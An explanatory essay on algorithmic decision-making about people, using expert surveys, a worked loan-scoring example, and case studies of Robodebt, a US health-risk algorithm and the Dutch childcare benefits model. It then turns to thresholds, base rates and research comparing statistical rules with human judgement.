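# Automated decisions about people, and whether humans are left out as algorithms write algorithms

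## Where the worry comes from and what it claims

In automated decision-making, software makes decisions about people, with or without a human signing them off. Banks use it to grant or refuse credit, employers to screen job applications, and states across the US to estimate whether a convicted person will reoffend. Critics complain of bias, secrecy and lost privacy. Another complaint is that people become raw material for these systems and may eventually have no part in running them.

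Both halves of that complaint appear in *Code-Dependent*, a February 2017 report from the Pew Research Center, an American polling and research organisation. Lee Rainie of Pew and Janna Anderson of Elon University wrote it after asking technology experts to look ten years ahead, to 2026.

### The canvassing of 2016

Between 1 July and 12 August 2016, Pew Research Center and Elon University invited nearly 8,000 experts and interested members of the public to complete an online questionnaire, and encouraged them to share the link. A total of 1,302 people answered the question about algorithms, and 728 of them explained their answers in writing. About four in five lived in North America, and more than half withheld their names. Elon's *The 2016 Survey* (2017), a second edition of the same findings, uses the word "canvassing" because the sample was not random. The organisers looked for people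 who are often quoted on technology or who had made insightful predictions in earlier rounds. The percentages therefore describe only those who replied.

Among respondents, 38% expected the positive effects of algorithms on individuals and society to outweigh the negative ones, 37% expected the reverse, and 25% expected an even balance. A respondent who expected mostly negative effects could just as well have been worried about job losses or biased data as about human control, so the 37% doesn't measure fear of losing that control. Rainie and Anderson sorted the written replies into seven themes and described support for each with words like "many" and "some", so the canvassing provides no figure for this fear.

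This fear is part of their third theme, that humanity and human judgment are lost when data and predictive modelling come first. In their summary, companies and governments treat people as an "input" to a process. As algorithms begin to write the algorithms, humans may drop out of that process altogether and let "the robots decide".

This summary combines anonymous answers on different subjects. A community advocate complained that businesses regard human resources as "an input in a business equation". The mention of robots came from a senior IT analyst, who wrote that ordinary users who rely on tools they do not understand will lose the ability to do without them, and will then let the robots decide. Neither mentioned software that writes software. That idea came from a third respondent, who gave no occupation and wrote that programmers had created the algorithms of the past but that future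 ones would "likely be evolved by intelligent/learning machines".

The respondent was more careful than the summary suggests. The full answer, in Elon University's *The 2016 Survey* archive of anonymous replies, adds that people may not understand where such algorithms came from, that this could be good or bad depending on the application, and that it will do more harm than good if the machines have autonomy. The sentence about humans losing their agency in the world follows these qualifications, but the summary of findings replaces them with an ellipsis. Rainie and Anderson also placed the answer among seven remarks under a heading about code taking over and humans left out of the loop. The other six concern baffled users, unaccountable institutions, manipulated consumers and superintelligent machines, and none deals with who writes the software that decides about people.

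Jonathan Grudin, a principal researcher at Microsoft, also dissented in his reply to the canvassing, which Elon University's *Code-Dependent* news release includes. He held that people create and adjust the algorithms, which "are not in control". He worried more about harmful consequences that nobody intended or noticed.

### What experts said later

Six years later, Pew and Elon asked about control directly. For *The Future of Human Agency*, Anderson and Rainie (2023) asked 540 respondents in the summer of 2022 whether, by 2035, the design of AI-driven machines and software would let people "easily be in control" of most decisions in their lives that involve technology. Fifty-six percent said no and 44% said yes.

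Given the question's wording, an expert who expected control to be possible but laborious, or easy in only a large minority of decisions, should have answered no. The 56% therefore doesn't show how many experts expected humans to have no part in decisions.

Those who answered no argued that powerful owners have little incentive to hand control to individuals, that people prefer convenience and have mostly declined control when offered it, and that the systems are too complex for users to steer and sometimes opaque even to their makers. Those who answered yes expected regulation, social norms and digital literacy to catch up, as they believed had happened with earlier technologies, and expected customers to demand products that left them in charge. Some respondents expected people to have more agency in some settings and less in others. Machine-written code was not a main theme in either camp's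 answers.

J. Nathan Matias, who leads the Citizens and Technology Lab at Cornell University, disagreed with how the question was framed. He argued that society will keep delegating decisions to bureaucracies, digital records and automated rules, and that people should ask which humans are in control, whether they understand what they operate, and whether anyone will hold them accountable.

More recent rounds lean the same way. In *Experts' views on being human in 2035*, from Elon's renamed Imagining the Digital Future Center, 44% of the experts consulted in 2025 expected more negative than positive change in individual agency by 2035, while 29% expected the reverse. *Building a Human Resilience Infrastructure for the AI Age* (Anderson and Rainie, 2026) canvassed 386 experts and found that their greatest worry was the loss of human agency, with loan approvals among the examples. It also found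 that 56% expected advanced AI to "influence, guide or control" most or nearly all human activities and decisions. The match with the earlier 56% is a coincidence, and influence is much weaker than control. The rounds also don't confirm one another as independent samples would, because for the 2022 canvassing Pew Research Center wrote first to a largely American list of experts that it and Elon had built up in previous studies.

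Pew Research Center's *Public Attitudes Toward Computer Algorithms* reports a survey of 4,594 American adults in May and June 2018. One scenario described an automated personal finance score that companies would use to offer deals and discounts. Although 54% thought the score would do a good job of identifying good customers, only 32% thought it fair to consumers, and 68% found it unacceptable. Evidently many people objected for reasons other than expecting the score to fail. The most common reason was privacy. For automated screening of job applications, the most common objection was the removal of the human element, which 36% of objectors mentioned. When Pew Research Center (2025) asked about AI more generally, a majority of Americans wanted more control over its use in their own lives.

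### One loan application

Suppose a woman applies online for an $8,000 loan to replace her car. The bank's software follows an algorithm, which Anderson and Rainie described in 2017 as instructions for solving a problem or completing a task, so a recipe is an algorithm too. The bank's algorithm uses three recorded facts about her, called features: her income last month, how many months she has been in her present job, and how many late payments she has made in the past two years.

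The algorithm turns the features into a score, a number meant to reflect how likely she is to repay. Let it award one point for every $100 of monthly income and two points for every month in the job, and take away 15 points for every late payment. She earned $3,200, has held the job for 14 months and has paid late once:

32 + 28 − 15 = 45

The bank refuses applicants who score below a threshold of 50, and she is five points short. If she applied again in three months, with the same income and the same late payment on record, she would score 51 and get the loan. Real systems can be far more elaborate (some firms build credit scores from thousands of data points), but they follow the same sequence of features, score, threshold and action.

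Three kinds of people are involved. The applicant is the affected person, the one the bank decides about. A loan officer who checks her case is the reviewer. If he grants the loan despite the 45, he makes an override, which is a departure from the system's output in an individual case. The designers are the people who chose the goal, the three features, the data, the threshold and the tests the system had to pass, even if they wrote none of its code.

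Engineers and lawyers use the metaphor of a loop to describe the reviewer's position. The loan officer is in the loop if no refusal goes out until he has approved it. He is on the loop if the software sends out refusals by itself while he watches the cases and can stop or reverse any of them. A credit manager who sets a target for bad debts and studies the monthly totals, but never sees this applicant's file, is over the loop. If the software refuses her and no employee is involved, humans are out of the loop.

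All four positions are on the bank's side of the transaction, so the applicant is in none of them, however attentive the loan officer is. *The Future of Human Agency* (2023), a reply to the 2022 canvassing that the respondent posted online, uses almost this case as an example of a decision outside our control, since the credit agency decides whether we may buy large items on credit. "Humans are out of the loop" can thus mean that borrowers have no say, which was already true when bank managers decided everything by hand, or that the bank's own staff have no say, which would be new.

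### Three claims in one

The worry of 2017 contains a separate claim about each of the three roles.

The claim about affected people is that institutions reduce them to data. One anonymous respondent to *Code-Dependent* doubted that any set of data could capture a person's needs, wants and hopes. A software security consultant complained, more practically, that correcting a mistaken credit report was already nearly impossible, despite clear laws that require support for doing so. For the claim to be true, something that matters to the decision must be missing from the features or wrong in them. Suppose the applicant paid late because her employer's payroll system had failed, and without that one mark she would have scored 60. The claim also requires that she cannot explain this to anyone able to act on it. If she can, the bank is dealing with more than her record, even though the record is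 incomplete.

There is a comparison to make as well, because a clerk with a paper form also works from a few recorded facts. One futurist in the canvassing traced the dehumanising effect of efficient systems back to the beginning of the industrial revolution. Stephen Downes, a researcher at the National Research Council of Canada, even expected more data to help borrowers, since banks could then stop judging them by race or postal code and would arguably lend to more people. If the complaint is about automation in particular, applicants must fare worse with the software than they did with the clerk. (Whether it would be wrong to treat a person as an input even when the score is accurate is a moral question, and these facts alone do not answer it.)

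The claim about reviewers is that they keep a formal role but have lost control. An anonymous participant in 2016 predicted that algorithms would distance managers from the decisions made in their name, giving them "plausible deniability" when things went wrong. Masha Falkov, an artist and glassblower, described the opposite in American health insurance, where some employees risk their jobs by deciding not to deny a patient a service. In Pew Research Center's *The Future of Human Agency*, Robert Atkinson, founder of the think tank Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, took comfort in the expectation that humans would be able to override most automated decisions. Paul Jones, an emeritus professor of information science, observed that people can override search engines' defaults but mostly do not. The two views are compatible, and the claim about reviewers combines them, holding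 that reviewers can override decisions but mostly do not.

For the worry to be right, the bank's decisions would have to come out much the same without the loan officer. A low rate of overrides does not establish that, because if the software were right in 99 cases out of 100, a diligent officer would agree with it 99 times. The cases that matter are those in which the software is wrong, such as that of the applicant with the payroll failure. An officer who sees "45, refuse" and signs has no effect on her case, but one who reads the file, telephones the employer and grants the loan has kept some control.

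The claim about designers is that they disappear once machines write the code. It is easily confused with two weaker claims. The first is that designers may stop writing the rules by hand. Machine learning could work out from past loans how many points to give for each month of employment, and a program search, in which software generates and tests candidate programs, could produce the whole formula. The second is that designers may stop understanding the result. Rebecca MacKinnon, then director of the Ranking Digital Rights project, said in the 2016 canvassing that algorithms driven by machine learning quickly become opaque even to their creators. But a bank that neither wrote nor understood its formula might still have chosen the loans the software learned from, the outcome it was to predict, the test it had to pass and the threshold of 50. Jeremy Foote, a computational social scientist,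 said in 2022 that systems may reach their designers' goals by unexpected or unintelligible routes, but that people are still deeply involved in setting parameters and adjusting the outputs. Designers would disappear only if software took over these choices too, or if people made them so blindly that they no longer controlled the result.

Any of the three claims could be true without the others. If a lender used a points table on paper and forbade its clerks to make exceptions, the claims about affected persons and reviewers would be true, but its designers would still be in charge. Another lender might let software write its entire formula but employ loan officers who talk to every rejected applicant and reverse one refusal in five. In that case, only the claim about designers would be true.

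## How a person is turned into data

Before a bank can score an applicant, the designers of its scoring system have to decide which facts about her it will use. If they leave out something relevant to the decision, or record it wrongly, no later step in the calculation will correct the error.

### From a person to a list of features

In the car loan example, the designers chose to record late payments but not the reasons for them. They then had to define a feature based on the payment history. "Late" could mean one day after the due date or thirty. A plain count over two years gives a payment missed last week the same weight as one missed 23 months ago.

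Records also have gaps. If an applicant's income is missing, the bank can decline to score her, ask her for it, treat "unknown" as its own category, or impute a value, which means filling in an estimate such as the average income of other applicants.

When software learns the formula from past cases, the designers also choose a target variable, the outcome the software will learn to predict. The bank wants customers who can comfortably repay, but its files don't record how comfortably anyone repaid. The designers might use whether past borrowers fell 90 days behind within two years as a substitute. A borrower who sold her furniture to keep up the payments then counts as a success, just like one who paid easily.

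After these choices, the result depends only on the list of features. Write x(a) for the list that the system holds on person a, and f for its formula. Her result is f(x(a)), and for any two people a and b:

if x(a) = x(b), then f(x(a)) = f(x(b))

This is as true of an elaborate machine-learning model as it is of a points table. The applicant whose employer's payroll system failed scores 45, and so does a man with the same income and the same time in his job who simply forgot to pay. (A formula with a random element could separate them, but only by luck.)

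Adding features makes identical lists rarer. Thirty yes-or-no features allow 2³⁰ combinations, more than a billion, so many borrowers would have a unique list. The bank would still ignore every difference that is not on the list, and its formula might give no weight to a listed difference that matters. But ignoring differences isn't always a fault. A lender that leaves religion off the list does so to treat applicants of different religions alike.

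### Robodebt: an average in place of a fact

Australia's Robodebt scheme miscalculated people's incomes on a national scale, using a simple rule and no machine learning. The Department of Human Services designed it to recover welfare benefits overpaid since the 2010–11 financial year, according to *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), an overview by the Australian financial regulator APRA. Benefits depended on what a person earned each fortnight, but the department relied on tax records that covered longer periods. It estimated fortnightly earnings by "income averaging", which divided the total evenly and assumed that the person had earned the same amount every fortnight.

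Take an invented worker who earns A$2,000 in each of 13 fortnights. Her job then ends, and she spends the other 13 fortnights of the year on benefits, earning nothing. Suppose that the benefit falls by 50 cents for every dollar of income above A$150 a fortnight. She had no income while she was on benefits, so she was entitled to the full amount and owes nothing. Averaging spreads her A$26,000 over the whole year:

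26,000 ÷ 26 = A$1,000 a fortnight

On paper she now has an income of A$1,000 in every fortnight on benefits, and seems to have received too much each time:

0.50 × (1,000 − 150) = A$425

Over 13 fortnights, this creates a false debt of 13 × A$425, or A$5,525.

A man who earned A$1,000 in every fortnight of the year, claimed benefits in 13 of them and declared no income would have the same annual earnings, fortnights on benefits and declared income as her, and so the same calculated debt, but he would owe the money. No formula could tell the two apart from those features alone, but their payslips would have shown the difference. The department could have treated a mismatch in the annual figures as a reason to ask for payslips, instead of treating the average as proof of a debt.

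The robodebt scheme ran from July 2015 to November 2019 and raised A$1.73 billion in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people, according to Broker Daily's *Royal commission finds robodebt scheme cruel and crude*. It had drawn heavy public criticism by the end of 2016, three years before the government stopped relying on income averaging alone.

The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, led by Catherine Holmes, a former chief justice of Queensland, reported in July 2023. According to its published summary, income averaging as the scheme used it was neither accurate nor lawful. In the preface, reprinted in Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023), Holmes called averaging without other evidence a "patently unreliable methodology". She had expected to explain how it became part of a government scheme, and was startled by how many other ways the scheme had failed the public. Prime Minister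 Albanese's statement, *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*, quotes her calling Robodebt "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". The inquiry also linked the scheme to at least three known suicides, according to TRT World's *Australia to pay $310 million to victims*.

The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) made 57 recommendations, including that agencies consult frontline staff while designing new programmes, document the assumptions behind their savings estimates, and make business rules and algorithms available to independent experts. An expert would have needed little more than the arithmetic above to find the flaw in Robodebt.

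The government has settled with claimants twice. In 2020, it agreed to refund more than A$720 million it had collected, drop A$400 million in further demands and pay A$112 million in compensation. The claimants appealed in September 2024, after the Royal Commission uncovered new evidence, and in 2025 the government agreed to pay another A$475 million, which the Federal Court approved on 23 June 2026. Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement* lists a further A$13.5 million for legal costs and up to A$60 million for administration, which brings the new settlement to as much as A$548.5 million. About 125,000 people registered for a share, an average of A$3,800 each. SBS News' *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved* (2026) puts the scheme's total cost to the government at more than A$2.4 billion. The law firm administering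 the settlement expects to make fixed payments between October 2026 and March 2027. Claimants who chose an individual assessment must wait until at least mid-2028.

### Predicting spending instead of illness

Robodebt's rule made no predictions, so its designers did not need a target variable. Designers of predictive software must choose one, and they can choose the wrong one even if every record is accurate and the software predicts well.

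The best-known example comes from American health care, where health systems used commercial software to find patients with complex needs and offer them extra help. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers, Vogeli and colleagues, 2019) compared one widely used program's scores with patients' actual health. According to *Dissecting algorithmic bias*, SCAN Health Plan's slides on the study, the program reached 70 million patients a year.

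The software gave each patient a risk score. According to lecture slides from MIT OpenCourseWare, the health system automatically identified patients above the 97th percentile for its care programme and referred those above the 55th for further consideration. The aim was to find people who would get sick, but the designers chose future health care costs as the variable to predict.

This choice was understandable, because sick people usually cost more than healthy ones and health systems already record what they spend. But because access to care was unequal, health systems spent less on Black patients than on White patients. The software learned this pattern from the spending data and gave Black patients lower scores than equally sick White patients. So at any given score, Black patients were considerably sicker than White patients. At the 97th percentile, they had on average 26% more chronic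 illnesses, according to a summary of the study on Longterm Wiki.

To estimate the effect, the researchers simulated a fairer selection. According to NIHCM's *Research Insights*, they replaced healthier White patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients from below it until the patients at the margin were equally healthy. This raised the Black share of patients selected for additional help from 17.7% to 46.5%.

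The designers could easily have missed this, because people usually test a prediction by comparing it with what happened, and the program predicted costs accurately. With better spending data, it would have reproduced the same gap more exactly. Somebody had to compare the scores with an outcome other than cost to find the fault, and the developers didn't need to do that to predict costs.

The researchers also had to choose a measure of health. They counted chronic conditions using medical records, which can miss illnesses in patients who rarely see a doctor. If undiagnosed illness was more common among Black patients, the real gap in health was wider than the study found. The researchers also found more signs of uncontrolled illness among the Black patients, so their evidence did not depend on diagnoses alone. These figures describe one program before late 2019 and do not show how health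 systems select patients today.

### Nationality in the Dutch childcare benefits model

Designers can also do damage by including a feature. In the Netherlands, the tax authority wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents of fraud and ordered them to repay thousands of euros in childcare benefit. DutchNews.nl (2021) quoted an adviser at Amnesty International who blamed a process that included "a xenophobic algorithm". The algorithm did discriminate, but it never decided whether anybody had to repay, and much of the harm came from officials and from how they and the courts applied the law.

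From 2013, the benefits office, then part of the tax authority, used a risk classification model to choose which applications its staff should check by hand before the monthly payments went out. *De verwerking van de nationaliteit van aanvragers van kinderopvangtoeslag*, the July 2020 investigation by the Dutch data protection authority (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens), describes the model. The office trained it on examples of correct and incorrect applications. The model compared each new application with those examples on a few dozen features, such as the distance between the family's home and the childcare centre, and produced a score between 0 and 1. In principle, staff checked every application that scored above 0.8 and the highest-scoring ones below that.

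One of the features was whether the applicant was Dutch. The office's director told investigators that not being Dutch raised the risk score, though it could never produce a high score by itself. Nationality has some bearing on the benefit, because foreigners qualify only if they live in the country lawfully. But the model had no feature for lawful residence, or for whether a citizen of another EU country had registered with a Dutch municipality. A foreign mother with a valid permit and a full right to the benefit therefore got the same value on this feature as a foreigner with no permit.

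On the model's May 2018 scorecard, a missing or unknown nationality earned the same points as one of the two definite answers.

The regulator, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, found that the office had not needed nationality for this purpose, because a less intrusive method was available, and that using nationality was discriminatory. In its *Besluit tot boeteoplegging* (2021), the regulator fined the finance minister a total of €2.75 million for unlawfully processing personal data.

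Deleting nationality would not have made the model neutral. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic machines* (2021) warns of proxies, which are seemingly neutral features, such as a postal code, that correlate with nationality or ethnicity. An April 2022 government analysis found that another indicator in the model, concerning age and the citizen service number, also had a discriminatory effect. The applicants selected for checks were often single, on low incomes and without Dutch nationality.

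This imbalance was not confined to the model. Equinet, the European network of equality bodies, has published odds ratios comparing how often parents of foreign descent and other parents came under investigation. For the risk model, the ratio was 8.39 in 2014 and 5.74 in 2018. At the lower ratio, if the model selected 2 in every 100 other parents, it would select between 10 and 11 in every 100 of foreign descent. A separate check that targeted large benefit payments had a ratio of 3.52 in 2018. An anti-fraud team of officials that pursued organised abuse had a ratio of 16.10 in 2014, almost twice the model's that year. These ratios don't explain why the groups fared so differently.

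Officials also relied on information that the model did not use. NL Times' *Tax Authority discriminated against parents with dual nationality* (2020) reported that the authority still held records of over 1.4 million people with dual nationality in May 2018, although it should have removed them in 2014. The risk model distinguished only between Dutch and non-Dutch applicants, so a second passport did not change a Dutch parent's score, but staff looked up second nationalities when they investigated organised fraud. The authority also kept secret blacklists of people whom staff suspected of fraud, some on unsubstantiated signals. According to a press report reposted by the AI Incident Database, being on a blacklist led to a higher risk score, so an official's hunch could become data that the model used to score a parent.

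Once the model had selected an application, an employee handled it. The benefits office examined this stage in *Resultaten van het onderzoek naar de gevolgen van de handmatige behandeling* (2024). Between 2013 and 2019 the model selected nearly 93,000 applications, about 26,000 for childcare benefit and the rest for rent benefit. Staff reduced or stopped the benefit in 60% to 70% of cases. They could see that the model had selected an application but not which features had raised its score.

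To find out whether staff treated these families more harshly, the office compared two sets of 600 childcare files, one selected by the model and the other taken from the check on large payments. The results were similar. Staff telephoned the family or a third party in 96 of the model's cases and 77 of the others. Where a parent had not fully answered a request for documents, they sent a reminder in 71 of 221 of the model's cases and 14 of 197 of the others. But they also marked 233 of the model's families for manual checks on any future change, compared with 186 of the others. The office concluded that there was no sign that staff treated families more harshly when the model had selected them.

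That conclusion is limited. The office's own staff collected the data, although two outside professors validated the design and results. Nobody reassessed whether the original decisions had been right. Both groups of families also faced the same regime, so equal treatment could still have been unjust. The office acknowledges that it applied the rules strictly until the end of 2019, and that this strictness and institutional bias together could make a check devastating for some parents.

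The same study gives another reason not to blame the model for the whole scandal. The model selected applications from more than 80,000 people, about 5,500 of whom have since been officially recognized as victims. The authority wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents, so most of them probably came under suspicion in some other way.

Politicians and judges contributed as well. DutchNews.nl's *Childcare benefit report slams failings which ruined lives* (2024) reports that a parliamentary inquiry found the government had acted illegally while MPs and the press hyped up fraud. The Raad van State, the country's highest administrative court, upheld judgments against affected parents. DutchNews.nl's *Highest Dutch court accused of ‘discrimination’ after childcare benefits scandal* (2021) quotes the head of the data protection authority calling those rulings unprecedented in their seriousness.

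The inquiry also found that people using the model misunderstood its target variable. The office had built it to find applications likely to contain errors, but they confused the risk of error with the risk of fraud. A parent who misjudges next year's childcare hours and one who invents a child both submit an incorrect application. The model's score could not distinguish them, so an official who read it as a sign of dishonesty was making an accusation that the data did not support.

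The model therefore unfairly affected which families faced a check. The consequences of a check depended on the rules, the officials who enforced them and the courts. The office stopped using the model in July 2020 and has since piloted a new one for rent benefit. In May 2026, a commission in the Netherlands urged a halt to data-driven fraud profiling, citing the risk of discrimination, according to NL Times.

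### What free text and language models change

These systems worked mostly with sums of money, dates and codes. A language model, which is software trained on large amounts of text to process and write ordinary sentences, can also use material that does not fit in a table. The loan applicant could explain in her own words that her employer's payroll system had failed, and attach a letter from the employer. A benefits agency could extract fortnightly earnings from payslips in dozens of different layouts, and would have less justification for averaging.

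The formal point about lists still holds, except that the list now includes the text of the letter. Two people rarely write the same letter, so almost every applicant would have a different list. The new problem is that people in the same position may look different. An applicant who describes the payroll failure fluently might get a better result than one who suffered the same failure but describes it in two clumsy lines in a second language.

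The letter also matters only as far as the designers allow. They might use the language model to extract a single yes-or-no feature, "late payment excused", and add it to the old points table. If the answer is yes and they have decided that an excuse cancels the 15-point penalty, the applicant scores 60 and gets her loan, but nothing else she wrote affects the score. Or they might have the software process the whole letter while keeping repayment as the target variable. Her excuse would then help her only if borrowers who wrote similar things had tended to repay, however good it was.

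Designers also choose which documents the system receives and whether anybody verifies them. Amnesty International argued that the nationality feature in the Dutch model revealed what its designers or users assumed about foreigners. In a system that processes letters, a written instruction about which excuses to believe could contain a similar assumption, and an applicant would have no say over that instruction, however much she wrote.

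## How scores become decisions, and how they compare with human judgement

A score affects people only once somebody decides what action follows from it. COMPAS, one of the most widely used risk assessment tools in American criminal justice, estimates whether a defendant will reoffend. *Understanding risk with FOTRES?* reports that defendants answer 137 questions after their arrest, and that two statistical models turn the answers into scores from 1 to 10. COMPAS labels scores from 1 to 4 "low", 5 to 7 "medium" and 8 to 10 "high". The scores are deciles, so an 8 ranks a defendant against a comparison group and doesn't mean an 80% chance of reoffending. People chose where "high" begins, and other people decide what happens to defendants who score in that range.

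### Setting the threshold

Decision theory has a simple rule for where to draw such a line. Suppose a benefits agency has software that estimates p, the probability that a claim is fraudulent, and must decide whether to stop the payments. The agency can wrongly stop an honest claimant's payments, which does harm W, or miss a fraud and keep paying, which does harm M. Assume that correct decisions do no harm.

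If the agency stops the payments, there is a probability of 1 − p that the claimant is honest, so the expected cost is (1 − p)W. If it keeps paying, the expected cost is pM. Stopping is the cheaper choice when

(1 − p)W < pM

which rearranges to

p > W / (W + M)

The threshold therefore depends only on how bad one mistake is compared with the other. If they are equally bad, the agency should stop payments when fraud is more likely than not. If cutting off an honest family is nine times as bad as paying a fraudster, it should wait until p exceeds 90%. If paying a fraudster is nine times as bad, 10% is enough. An official who sets the threshold at 10% is therefore treating a missed fraud as nine times as bad as a wrongful stop, even if he has never compared the two.

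The software supplies p, but it can't supply W and M, and whoever chooses them makes the moral decision. Take the woman who wants a car loan, and let p now be the probability that she defaults. Suppose the bank loses $5,000 on a default and earns $1,000 on a loan that the borrower repays. Its threshold for refusal is 1,000 / 6,000, or about 17%, so it refuses her if her risk is 25%. But a wrongful refusal also hurts her. If she would lose $1,500 in wages for lack of a car, and the bank counted that, W would rise to $2,500 and the threshold to 2,500 / 7,500, or 33%. She would get the loan on exactly the same prediction. (A full account would also include what a default would cost her, which would pull the threshold down again.)

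The rule also works only if the probabilities are right for the people they describe. *Against Predictive Optimization* (Wang, Kapoor and colleagues, 2023) gives an example from pre-trial detention. The developers of the Public Safety Assessment used 1.5 million cases from 300 American jurisdictions, but in some places that adopted it, the rate of violent reoffending was less than a tenth of the rate in those cases. As a result, thresholds that made sense for the original data led those places to detain too many people.

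### When most flags are wrong

Rare events cause trouble even for software with a low error rate. Let 100,000 people claim a benefit, 1% of them fraudulently. The software flags 80% of the frauds and only 5% of the honest claimants:

- Fraudulent claimants: 1,000, of whom it flags 800
- Honest claimants: 99,000, of whom it flags 4,950

It flags 5,750 people in all, of whom 800, or about 14%, are dishonest. About six in seven of the people it flags have done nothing wrong, because there are so many more honest claimants whom it can flag by mistake.

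The agency could still advertise the software as 95% accurate, since it classifies 94,850 of the 100,000 correctly. But a rule that flagged nobody would be 99% accurate. If the vendor had tested the same software on a sample in which half the claims were fraudulent, 94% of its flags would have been right.

Whether the agency should act on its 5,750 flags depends on the action it is considering. Immediately stopping payments to everyone flagged would produce 4,950 wrongful stops and 800 correct ones, so by the threshold rule it makes sense only if a missed fraud is more than about six times as bad as a wrongful stop. Responding to a request for payslips would take an honest claimant an hour, so the same flags might easily justify sending one to everyone flagged.

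### Why formulas beat experts

Still, officials might not do better without the software. A caseworker who picks out suspicious claims by instinct faces the same 99,000 honest claimants and may well flag more of them. The strongest argument for algorithms rests on this comparison with human judgement, and it is older than the digital computer.

In the 1920s the sociologist Ernest Burgess worked with the Illinois parole board to predict which prisoners would reoffend. *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making* (Recht, 2025) describes how Burgess scored each man 0 or 1 on 21 factors, such as whether he had held a job before, and added up the scores. One of the 68 men with at least 16 favourable factors committed another crime, compared with 19 of the 25 men with fewer than five.

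Burgess then compared his sums with two prison psychiatrists' opinions of 1,000 men. When the psychiatrists expected a man to keep his parole, the first was right 85% of the time and the second 80%, compared with 86% for the sums. When they expected a violation, the first was right 30% of the time and the second 51%, compared with 51% for the sums. The psychiatrists could also answer "uncertain", while the sums gave a prediction for everyone.

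The American psychologist Paul Meehl collected a dozen more such studies in his book *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* (1954). He asked whether an expert's informal judgement or a statistical rule predicted better when both had the same information about a person and a short list of possible outcomes. The rule was seldom worse and often much better. In *Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (2000), Grove, Zald and colleagues pooled the research on human health and behaviour and found that mechanical methods were about 10% more accurate on average, and substantially better in 33% to 47% of the studies, depending on the analysis. By Recht's count of the 136 comparisons, people were clearly better in fewer than 6%, and close to half were near-ties. When the two are about equally accurate, the rule is still cheaper, because it requires adding up 21 ones and zeros instead of employing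 two psychiatrists.

Recht argues that the result is true almost by definition. Group people by their list of features, so that everyone in a group looks the same on paper, and let q be the share of a group who go on to default. Anyone who has only the list must treat the whole group alike, so call the prediction for each of them p. If the penalty for a prediction is the square of its distance from what happened (1 for a default, 0 for repayment), the average penalty in the group is

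q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p²

and it is smallest when p = q. The best possible prediction is the group's own default rate, which a clerk can estimate by counting past cases. If the designers use the costs W and M as the penalty instead, the same reasoning gives the threshold rule, with q in place of p.

The formula also shows that inconsistency raises the average penalty. Suppose 30% of a group default. Predicting 30% for everyone gives an average penalty of 0.21. An expert who says 20% on some days and 40% on others, for people with identical records, is right on average but has an average penalty of 0.22. Formulas make the same prediction for any two people with the same list, which the previous section treated as a weakness, but this is a strength when the list contains everything the expert has to go on.

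Experts often object that they notice things a score leaves out. Meehl gave the example of a professor who, according to a table, goes to the cinema on 90% of Fridays, but who has a broken leg this Friday. Anyone who knew about the leg would change the forecast. A loan applicant who paid late because her employer's payroll failed is a similar case. Meehl accepted that experts may spot such cases, but wanted someone to count how often they are right when they say a case is different. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang made a similar count for bail decisions in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, and found that 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it.

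Counting is a fair reply for a bank with thousands of customers. But an applicant has only one application, and as Recht points out, she cares more about the effect on her than about the average. Recht also stresses that Meehl never wanted to abolish clinicians and thought them indispensable for open-ended questions. Rules also become outdated as populations change. Some medical risk scores stay the same for decades although they lose their value within years.

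### Bail decisions and the missing outcomes

Most of the studies in Meehl's tradition were small. *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2018) applied machine learning to bail. American judges decide millions of times a year whether to jail a defendant before trial, and each decision depends on a prediction of what the defendant would do if released.

Comparing software with judges on past cases is hard because the records show whether released defendants committed crimes, but not whether jailed defendants would have. If the software would have released a man whom the judge jailed, the software might have been right, or the judge might have noticed something in the courtroom, such as a threat, that was missing from the data. Lenders' records have the same gap. According to Wang and colleagues, the American lender Upstart has default data only for people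 who received a loan.

Kleinberg and colleagues relied on courts assigning cases to judges almost at random. In a simplified version with invented numbers, a lenient and a strict judge each receive 1,000 defendants, and the random assignment makes the two groups alike. The lenient judge releases 900 and the strict one 800. The software ranks the lenient judge's 900 by risk, and the researchers count the riskiest 100 as jailed. This leaves 800 released defendants, as many as the strict judge has, and there are records of what all of them did. If they committed fewer crimes than the strict judge's 800, the software chose better whom to jail. The method can't assess defendants whom even the lenient judge jailed, so any simulation that releases them has to estimate how they would have behaved.

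In one simulation, crime fell by up to 24.7% with the same share of defendants in jail, or jailing fell by up to 41.9% with no increase in crime. A city could choose either result or something in between, and the choice amounts to setting W and M. The researchers also considered whether judges had sensibly pursued goals that the software ignored, such as preventing violence or reducing racial inequality. But every category of crime fell, including violent crime, and the gains were possible while racial disparities shrank.

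This evidence is impressive because it compares the software with working judges on real cases. But it comes from a simulation, and "up to" means the top of a range. In the simulation, the software's ranking alone decided who went to jail, whereas judges who receive such a ranking can ignore it.

### Untrained people and unpredictable lives

In the same year, Julia Dressel and Hany Farid published an experiment that seemed to show the opposite. They recruited 400 people online and showed each one short descriptions of 50 real defendants, giving only sex, age, current charge and earlier offences. The participants, who had little or no expertise in criminal justice, predicted whether each defendant would commit another crime within two years. They were right 62% of the time, and COMPAS 65%.

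Lin, Jung and colleagues (2020), in *The limits of human predictions of recidivism*, repeated the experiment and got nearly the same result, 64% against 65%. Dressel and Farid had told participants after every answer whether it was correct, which a judge seldom finds out. In their data, 48% of the defendants had reoffended, so reoffending wasn't rare. Lin and colleagues also asked about violent crime, for which the rate was 11%, with and without feedback. COMPAS was right 89% of the time, while participants were right 83% of the time with feedback and 60% without it. They overestimated the danger, although the instructions repeatedly stated the true rate.

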